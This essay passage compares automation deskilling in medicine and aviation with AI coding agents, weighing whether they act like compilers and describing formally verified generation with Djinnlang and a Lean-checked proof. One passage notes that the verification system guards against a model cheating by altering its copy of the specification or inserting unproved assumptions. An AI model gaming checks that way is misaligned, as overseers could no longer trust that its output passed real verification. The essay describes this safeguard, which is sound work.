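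Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who use AI perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

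The researchers used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have lowered the rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have less time or be more tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether they only changed their habits. The mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds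 that the researchers did not know how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

Budzyń and colleagues raised several of these problems themselves. Their second group of patients contained more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex left the size of the fall almost unchanged, but the team could not adjust for workload. They chose a short period because they reasoned that experienced endoscopists would hardly get better or worse for other reasons in a few months.

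On days with AI, the same centres' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before AI arrived, and the reason is unclear. Doctors who had lost some skill might do worse even with AI's help, but heavier workloads or different patients would also have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. The researchers suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unassisted doctors in them may already have got used to it.

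van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, proposed that doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may spend more of their attention on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless if hospitals make sure that doctors can still work without the AI, and they recommend regular sessions with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

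Two other studies have found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre between 2021 and 2023. Detection without AI did not decline, and the better doctors improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss.

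The second study is a Norwegian trial, which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed for the purpose. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

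| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' performance hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

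Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have been waiting for its box to appear even when working without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a temporary bad habit, which is less serious than losing an ability. The choice of measure may also matter. The Norwegian trial did not count the smallest polyps, and the Polish study found no change in advanced adenomas, so both are consistent with AI mainly affecting the detection of small growths.

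A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one medical study, the Polish one. Mori told Lenharo that the effect still needs confirming and that nobody has an established remedy.

### Pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. On a Boeing 747-400, the autopilot can steer, the autothrottle sets the speed, and a display called the flight director gives steering guidance to a pilot flying by hand. A flight management computer stores the route and follows it from point to point. In principle, a pilot can do all of this without automation.

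Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether airline pilots could still fly without automation. They recruited 16 working pilots with an average of almost 18,000 hours in the air. Each spent about five hours in NASA's 747-400 simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport that few of them knew, with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

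The pilots could still control the aircraft. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off to keep their skills sharp, yet the group flew nearly as accurately without these aids as with them. On the way in to the airport, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 attempts with the aids off and never with them on. They missed more of their speed and altitude targets when flying by hand, but on the approach to the airport the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

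The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight in their heads, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work." They had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, something none of the 16 ever practised. All but one could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they missed their assigned altitude in five of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand with the computer, their altitude errors had averaged under 1,000 feet. The researchers also disabled the cockpit's automatic warnings and made instruments fail, to see whether the pilots would notice and check the other instruments. Here too, problems were more frequent and more serious than in steering.

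About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when everything was automated, compared with 7% when they flew with the fewest aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks. That fits Bainbridge's account, although it may be that less attentive pilots do worse at everything.

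The results match those of a 1971 experiment in which pilots learned to fly by instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had faded. Neither study shows that every faded skill is worth restoring. Navigating by beacon matters less as backup computers improve, but failing to notice that an instrument is wrong is dangerous on any aircraft.

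### Practice by order

In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift, and the crew never understood what was happening. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

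Regulators have responded with both rules and advice. The rules require airline pilots to return to a simulator regularly, usually at least once a year, for checks or training in emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. Since 2019 American airlines have also had to train pilots to fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand and to cope with false airspeed readings. Pilots who have not practised instrument flying for six months may not fly by instruments until they have made up the missing practice.

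Regulators mostly recommend hand flying on ordinary flights rather than require it. The FAA, the American regulator, issued a safety alert in 2013 and updated it in 2017, asking airlines to include manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks. The update cites Casner's study. The FAA's longer set of recommendations, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and to practise with different combinations of aids switched off. EASA, the European regulator, gives similar advice in a bulletin that describes its recommendations as not mandatory.

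So the law guarantees pilots practice in the simulator, and airlines decide how much they get in the air. Simulators are good for practising rare emergencies, but a few sessions a year may do little for the mental skills that Casner found weakest, which need frequent use. Pilots want more practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, summarises a survey whose 5,650 respondents considered manual flying essential and thought that pilots lose the skill without regular practice. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring skill, but the respondents are the people who would have to take over from the automation.

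### Who answers for the mistake

Most programmers stopped learning assembly language without such arrangements. A programmer is responsible for whether the program works, but rarely has to take over from the compiler halfway through. If the compiler has a bug, its developers fix it for everyone, as IBM's group did with Fortran.

Accountants, doctors and pilots, by contrast, remain responsible for work that they have automated. A Finnish accountant can be legally responsible for a tax report even when software did the calculations, and in extreme cases can go to prison for misconduct. A doctor remains responsible for the examination when the AI is off or misses a growth, and a captain for the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Esko Penttinen, who worked on the accounting study, argues that people have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from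 the technology. He sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks that they no longer understand. A programmer who must approve an AI's code may have the same problem.

An old skill still matters when someone is responsible for the work of a machine that may be wrong or unavailable. Engineers who replaced slide rules with calculators were still responsible for their bridges, but they no longer needed the old skill because they could rely on the arithmetic. How people should keep a skill depends on how quickly they will need it. The accountants had months to relearn theirs and could hire experts from the software's maker, whereas the Air France crew had less than four and a half minutes. An endoscopist has time to look twice but may never hear about a missed growth, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors still find enough growths without AI has to switch it off now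 and then and count how many they find.

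## Whether AI code generation is a layer like a compiler

A programmer who approves a coding agent's code without understanding it has little to worry about if the agent is another kind of compiler. Otherwise, the programmer is in much the same position as the Finnish accountants. Since about 2023, programmers have been arguing over whether coding agents are a kind of compiler.

### The case for the likeness

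Vivek Haldar, who writes about programming, made the comparison early, in *LLMs are compilers*. He argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI inside a coding agent, translates English into a high-level language just as a compiler translates a high-level language into assembly. His evidence came from Copilot, an early coding assistant. On a set of problems from introductory programming courses, Copilot solved half straight away and 60% of the rest after someone reworded the problem, for a total of 80%. When its code was wrong, people tended to reword the request or write the code themselves rather than debug it. Fortran users treated machine code in much the same way. Haldar expected the models to eventually become as reliable as compilers.

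The software entrepreneur Anil Dash took up the idea three years later, in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026). Dash remembers older programmers who at first read the assembly their compilers produced, to see if they liked it, and who gradually stopped looking. He thinks teams can stop looking at agents' code too, if they write specifications, give the agents enough background and enough computing power to try several versions, and test the results. People would do some of the testing, with a named person accountable for it. He admits that programmers will grieve. He thinks writing elegant Python may end up like writing finely tuned assembly, with a market only "on the edges".

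Both arguments start from the fact that programmers stopped reading compiler output. Programmers fiercely resisted compilers in the 1950s, as Haldar notes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, but Fortran won them over because its output was good. Winning over the people who doubt coding agents would take something similar, but they disagree about what.

### Would the same output every time be enough?

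The most common objection to the comparison is that language models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. An agent asked twice to add error handling to a function may catch exceptions the first time and return error codes the second. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, considers this difference more important than how abstract the language is. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. He points out that much of ordinary computing is already unpredictable. A garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs, runs at unpredictable times. Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, take turns in an order that changes from run to run. He says programmers can cope with language models the way they cope with this, through detailed specifications,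 tests and human checks.

These are good examples, but they don't quite support him. A garbage collector may run at any moment without changing the program's result, because the language's definition fixes that result. Programmers usually consider it a bug if the order of the threads changes the result. They tolerate variation in how the machine reaches an answer as long as something determines what the answer must be.

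Determinism also guarantees less than the objection implies. A translator that turned every minus sign into a plus would be deterministic but wrong. Conversely, GCC and Clang produce different machine code from the same C, as do different releases of GCC, and hardly anyone minds because all of it does what C's definition requires. Trail of Bits itself comes close to saying this when it describes a compiler's one job as preserving a program's meaning while changing its form.

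To show that language models fail to preserve a program's meaning in translation, Trail of Bits asked three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three gave the same Python function, which also adds 1. But C's ordinary integers have a fixed size, usually 32 bits, so adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 overflows, whereas Python's integers grow as large as necessary. Trail of Bits counts this difference as a change of meaning.

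That verdict is harsh. C's definition lets a program do anything when such a number overflows, so the Python is right wherever C defines a result. It would be wrong for a programmer who had relied on a particular compiler's behaviour, and plainly wrong if the original had used C's unsigned numbers, which have to wrap round to zero. The three models agreed perfectly, so the problem was not a lack of determinism. Their agreement is also awkward for Haldar, because building a reliable system from unreliable parts usually depends on the parts failing independently, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all three models make.

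### Splitting $100 among three people

Suppose somebody asks an agent for a function that will "split $100 evenly among three people". A program that works in whole cents has at least three reasonable ways to do it:

| Shares | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $33.33, $33.33, $33.33 | $99.99 | Even, but a cent is missing |
| $33.34, $33.33, $33.33 | $100.00 | Exact, but one person pays a cent more |
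| $33.34, $33.34, $33.34 | $100.02 | Even, but two cents too many |

Each could be what the person wanted, because no document defines what "evenly" means for the odd cent. An app that tells friends roughly what they owe can lose a cent, a restaurant might prefer to round up, and an accounting system has to be exact. In C, by contrast, 10000 / 3 is 3333, because the language's definition says that dividing whole numbers drops the remainder. A programmer can look up that rule, and a compiler that gave 3334 would have a bug.

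Alperen Keles, a computer scientist, has used this kind of gap to argue that making models more accurate will not turn them into compilers. He imagines a model that never makes a mistake in the usual sense and always returns a sensible program. Asked for a note-taking app, it would still have to choose how to store the notes, what to do when two people edit the same one, and who can read them. Compilers also make decisions for programmers, such as which register holds which number, but the language's definition limits them to decisions that don't change the result.

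Compilers go wrong in a similar way when a language's definition leaves something out. C's definition doesn't cover running time, so Clang could put a timing leak into the Kyber encryption code without breaking any rule. To prevent such leaks, Trail of Bits has since written extensions to LLVM, the project that includes Clang, that let programmers require code to take the same time whatever the secret is.

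The best answer to Keles is that clients have always asked for software in loose English, and human programmers have always filled the gaps. That's true, but a programmer who writes the division by hand runs into the leftover cent and has to decide what to do with it. Even if the decision is bad, at least one person knows about it. If an agent writes the function and nobody reads it, the company may not find out about the decision until an audit. An agent can list its assumptions or ask questions first, which helps as long as somebody reads them.

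The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a more sweeping case against programming in English in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He objected to the assumption that people would have less to do if machines understood their native languages, since changing the language in which two parties communicate can make more work for both. He thought that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that modern science owed a great deal to the symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others. Formal notation, he argued, obeys a few simple rules that exclude most nonsense automatically. Ordinary language feels natural, he wrote, because it is so easy to use for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

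He also suspected that machines which people could program in their native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". He was too pessimistic, since these machines now exist and plenty of people with no training get useful programs out of them. But he was right that ordinary language is bad at precision. Lawyers drafting a statute, for example, need precise English, so they write a strange and difficult version of it that takes years of training to interpret.

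### What teams keep

The computer scientist David Kopec pointed out another difference in a December 2025 post on why going from C to Java is unlike going from Java to a language model. Programmers who gave up C for Java stopped producing C, but those who give up Java for an agent still end up with Java. The agent generates source code from a prompt, people revise that code by hand or with more prompts, and a compiler then turns it into something the machine can run. So the source code is an intermediate product, and the agent is a new way of writing it.

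A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Kopec's post disagreed. They had used an AI to clean up a database, and it had produced hundreds of commands but never a program. Kopec replied that the commands were the intermediate product, and that the commenter had run them without reviewing them.

O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* uses the phrase "repository of determinism" for the level at which people look to find out exactly what a program will do. Assembly programmers had to look at the binary digits. Fortran moved the repository up to the source code, though only once compilers had become trustworthy. Agents haven't yet moved it up to English, because English descriptions leave out details such as who pays the extra cent when an amount doesn't divide evenly.

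Some people expect this to change. *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error* criticises Elon Musk's prediction in early 2026 that AI would "just create the binary directly" by the end of the year. With a few weeks left, the companies whose agents write the most code still merge source code and report how much of it there is. Stephen Cass of the magazine IEEE Spectrum has raised a more cautious version of the idea, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*. He asked whether AI might write the intermediate code that compilers use internally, since high-level languages exist for people's benefit. He still expects programmers to choose the interfaces and algorithms.

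*LLM as compiler* (2025) answers Kopec more directly, proposing that a team store the specification as its source and treat the generated code as a cache, which saves time but which anyone could delete and regenerate. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant asked how a regenerated program would avoid breaking the data that the old one had stored. Another mentioned the workarounds that build up in an old program for reasons nobody wrote down. A third, told that the specification could become more detailed, asked how far that would be from programming.

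Regenerating the bill-splitting function can change who is charged the extra cent. The old version may have charged the first person on the list, and the new one may charge the last. Both versions add up to the right total, but a refund calculated by the new one won't match a payment recorded by the old one. Old code contains thousands of such decisions, and a team that keeps the code keeps them all, even the ones it has forgotten. With a compiler, the source code settles nearly all such decisions, so programmers can routinely discard the output and compile again.

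### The odds for a hundred unread changes

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program without anyone reading them, and each change has an independent 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If each change is right with a probability of 0.9999, the figure rises to about 0.99. An error rate of one in a hundred would be excellent for a person whose work somebody checks, but it is far too high for a layer whose output nobody checks.

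Real errors don't occur independently. An agent that has misunderstood one part of a program may get every change to that part wrong and everything else right. This clustering raises the chance that a batch of 100 has no errors, but the batches that do have errors have more of them.

The same arithmetic shows what Haldar and Dash hope to gain from testing. If tests catch 99 of every 100 wrong changes, they cut an error rate of one in 100 to about one in 10,000, and the probability that 100 changes are all correct rises from 0.37 to 0.99. But the tests have to check for the right result. If an agent writes a test from the same misreading of the request that produced the faulty code, the code will pass.

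A bug fix for Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that finds copied code, shows how much depends on the tests. When the tool crashed for one user, the user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a detailed fix, which stopped the crash but left the tool producing no output. The company's reviewer noticed because the existing tests failed, and then found that the original function had been fine. The crash came from two of the user's files, whose names differed only in capital letters and which the computer could not tell apart.

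In the other case, some of the tests were missing. According to *Let's talk about LLMs*, the internet company Cloudflare used agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and had other agents review the code. The first public version could not run the framework's own basic example, and outsiders found security holes in it. The agents had brought over the original tests feature by feature, which covered normal use well, but had left out some of the awkward ones that check whether a protection fails safely. The article also cites figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for programmers. The share of changes to main codebases that passed had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years and well below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. The figures count only failures that the tests caught, not errors that got through, and AI may not be the only cause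 of the drop.

How much this matters depends on the program. *I still care about the code* (2025), by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests weighing how likely an error is, how much damage it could do, and how likely someone is to notice it. It recommends imagining that you are on call for the application and could be woken at night, then asking when you would accept a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines that nobody had read. Reading everything does not fully solve the problem, because someone who reviews hundreds of changes that are nearly all correct is doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

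Compilers have bugs too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random, valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Whenever two compilers disagreed, at least one of them had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers had not known about. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

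Millions of people had used those compilers without much trouble, which suggests that ordinary programs seldom trigger the bugs. The developers also fixed many of them. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests against LLVM overnight and found neither a crash nor a wrong result. If LLVM had failed on three in a million such programs, a clean run would have had only about a 5% chance, so the true rate was probably lower. This estimate applies only to the kind of program Csmith generates, since other generators have found other bugs. Agents are still far less reliable. They often fail to finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, although an unfinished task is often easier to spot than a wrong instruction in compiled code.

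CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a computer-checked proof that the machine code does what the C source specifies. Yang and colleagues found a few faults in the parts the proof didn't cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong code.

Very few people use a verified compiler, however, so Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, doesn't think perfection separates compilers from language models. When a user reports a bug in Clang, its developers can find and fix the faulty lines for every user, and add a test that stops the bug from returning. When a model writes bad code, nobody can find the numbers inside the model that are responsible and change only those. A team can repair the code and add a test, but that protects only its own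 project. The next version of the model may make fewer such errors, but nobody can promise that it won't repeat that one.

Eline still expects language models to write plenty of ordinary software. In *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), Lee Pike also argues that neither a model nor code it generates on demand can feasibly replace a compiler. Both views are compatible with an AI writing a compiler once, as Claude did in February 2026, because people can then test and correct it like any other program.

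### Specifications with exactly one answer

If a model cannot be trusted to translate correctly, software can limit or check what it does. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 159 studies of language models in compilers. In some, the model only chooses from optimisations the compiler already has, so a poor choice makes the program slower but not wrong. They conclude that when the model rewrites the code itself, something else has to validate the result. *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) includes this condition in its title.

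In September 2026 three computer scientists at Harvard met that condition with a small programming language. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a system in which the programmer writes only a formal specification. A language model writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and Dafny, an existing verification system, checks the proof.

Other researchers had combined models with proofs before, but an ordinary formal specification can leave as much open as an English one. Henniger and colleagues therefore require two more proofs for each function. The model must prove that every valid input has at least one output that fits the specification, and also that it never has two. In symbols, if q(x, o) means that output o fits the specification for input x:

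```
for every valid x:  there is some o with q(x, o)
for every valid x:  if q(x, o1) and q(x, o2), then o1 = o2
```

In this notation, with amounts in cents, a rule for splitting a bill among three people would look roughly like this:

```
func split(total: int) -> s: seq<int>:
    |s| = 3
    s[0] + s[1] + s[2] = total
    for a in s:
        for b in s:
            a <= b + 1
    s[0] >= s[1] >= s[2]
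```

The lines are conditions that must all hold, not steps for the machine to carry out. There are three shares, they add up to the total, no share is more than a cent above another, and the larger shares come first. For 10,000 cents, the only answer that fits is 3334, 3333, 3333. Without the last line there would be three answers, because any of the three people could pay the extra cent. The model could not prove that the answer was unique, so the specification would not compile. If the programmer had written that all three shares were equal, no answer would fit, and the proof that an answer exists would fail. The English request contains the same contradiction, and the person who typed it and the agent may never notice.

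The system also guards against cheating by the model. Before checking a solution, it translates the specification again, in case the model has altered its copy, and it rejects any solution that contains commands for assuming a fact without proof. Henniger and colleagues point out that the check doesn't depend on trusting the model. Because the specification determines every result, nobody has to read the program, and a team can delete it and have it written again.

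They tried the system on three specifications, with two models. These are the costs at list prices, and the times, for the first version that passed every check:

| Program | Lines of specification | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | $51, 1.8 hours | $4.31, 13 minutes |
| Data compressor | 81 | $236, 6.3 hours | $8.87, 23 minutes |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | $73, 1.3 hours | $3.02, 13 minutes |

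Both models proved everything they had to. The costs are absurd by the standards of modern compilers, as Henniger and colleagues acknowledge, but less so by those of 1957. GPT-6 Astra took about 17 seconds for each line of the compressor's specification, and IBM's 704 took nearly eight seconds for each Fortran statement in the example that Backus's group published.

The cheaper programs were much slower. After a round of optimisation, Claude's compressor handled four megabytes of text in 0.63 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's took 25.6 seconds. Before that round, GPT-6 Astra's version had crashed on every large file in the speed test because it ran out of one kind of memory. Its proof was sound but covered only what the program computed, and nobody had specified how much memory or time it could use.

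Specifications didn't save much writing, either. GPT-6 Astra's first versions of the three programs had 76, 72 and 187 lines of code, about as many as the specifications. By contrast, Fortran produced an average of seven machine instructions for every statement. The programmer gains the checking and doesn't have to worry about speed, which matters because the faster versions were several times longer. Djinnlang's own translator is an extreme case, with a 4,088-line specification, a 4,715-line program and another 31,823 lines of proof. Some of the specification's lines are deliberate repetition that gives the verifier more to check. GPT-6 Astra wrote all of that over several days, at an estimated $1,950. Trying to prove things about the specification while it was still a draft exposed four real mistakes.

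The language cannot yet describe programs whose threads share memory, and it would not stop a timing leak like Kyber's. If a model fails to find a proof, which never happened in the trials, the programmer cannot tell whether the specification is impossible, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. A bug in the verifier could let a wrong program through, and by design no human would be reading the code to catch it.

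### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a far larger piece of AI output on similar terms, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found with Claude and published on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, specifies where the zeta function equals zero, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that somebody, in practice a computer, has checked down to the basic rules of logic.

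Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted every step. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Using independent checkers was a sensible precaution, because Lean itself had had a bug of the kind that might let a false proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, had noted the bug the week before.

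Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and began a version for human readers. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before most of them could explain why, much as a programmer can trust a compiled program without following its machine code.

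The checkers could not verify that the theorem in the files was really the Riemann hypothesis. People had to read the statement, which takes about twenty lines together with a few related theorems, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. The main line was already in Mathlib, and its history shows how easily such a statement can go wrong. David Loeffler, who with Michael Stoll wrote *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), first announced a version that did not exclude the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, spotted the danger that if this value happened to be 0, the formal statement would be false, and so impossible to prove, only because of that arbitrary choice. The value turned out to be about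 −0.977, so the omission did no harm, but the library's statement now excludes 1 anyway.

A formal proof can also be valid without proving a paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, many of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena counted about 38 out of 290 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who saw only that the proof had passed Lean's check could easily have been misled.

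The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, since mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and will never want to change it. Companies often change their minds about what their software should do, and in many cases nobody has written it down. A verifier can reject a specification that contradicts itself or leaves a choice open, but not one that describes the wrong thing. The rule above for splitting the bill gives exactly one answer for every total, but it is still the wrong rule if one of the three people ordered much less than the others.

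## What programmers learn and forget when AI writes the code

People who approve an agent's code or write the specification for it have to understand programs. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether people who learn with AI fail to acquire that understanding, but hardly any on whether experienced programmers lose it.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does a task during practice, from learning, the change that lasts after practice ends. Practice that feels hard because people have to recall things and correct their own errors often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction in a review of the evidence on AI. As with calculators, researchers have to test people without the tool to measure learning, preferably after a delay.

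Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran such a test with logic puzzles, though without the delay. They asked 124 American adults to put six objects in order using five clues. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. The help was a button that revealed the right position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. Wu and colleagues then predicted the final unaided scores from the scores in the middle period. The predictions were too low by 0.15 correct objects a minute for people who had not asked for help, and too high by 0.22 for people who had. Both groups were placing between three and four objects a minute at the time.

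People who spent more of each puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for that time, the number of requests made no difference. But participants chose when and how often to ask, so these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. In the randomized comparison, the group with the cheapest help improved less than the group with none, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

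### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind on programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on the company's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once, such as continuing other work while it waits for a website to reply.

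Everyone had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then a program that fetches records and handles missing ones. They all had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a correct solution to either task on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, work out what code did and answer questions about Trio's concepts. To avoid penalising slips of syntax, Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code.

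People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The effect size is 0.74, which means the average person in the AI group would have scored lower than about 77% of the people without AI. The gap may be a little smaller than the difference between these averages, since Shen and Tamkin also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although everyone with AI finished and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

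The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the ones about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, but they have a plausible explanation for it. People without AI made more mistakes, a median of three against one, and had to work out what had gone wrong. A typical Trio mistake is to leave out one word:

```
trio.sleep(1)          # the program carries on without pausing
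await trio.sleep(1)    # the program waits one second
```

The first line doesn't stop the program. Python only prints a warning that something was "never awaited". A person who has puzzled over that warning and found the missing `await` knows what it means the next time, an idea the quiz covered. If an assistant puts in the `await`, the person may never see the warning.

The main study shows little about how much time AI saves people on work they already know how to do, because Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints that removed one of the assistant's advantages. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, before the hints were added, AI users were clearly faster, partly because some of the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio.

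### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
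| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the 67% average of the group without AI. This doesn't show that asking questions protects people from the loss, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and perhaps the stronger or more curious programmers chose to ask questions. The 67% is an average over everyone in the group without AI, including both stronger and weaker programmers. Anthropic also draws no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

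The two people in the top row got the best result even though the assistant wrote their code. If that held for more people, it would suggest that someone can learn to understand code without writing it, provided they keep asking about it. Retyping the code does not seem to have the same effect. The nine people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as the nine who pasted it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke was baffled that anyone would retype AI-generated code. Half of the AI group retyped at least some of it, and he points out that without them, the AI group was 25% faster. Leaving out half of a group after seeing the results is risky, because the people who pasted may have been faster workers anyway. But agents that edit files directly remove the need to retype, so he is probably right that the experiment understates how much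 time AI can save.

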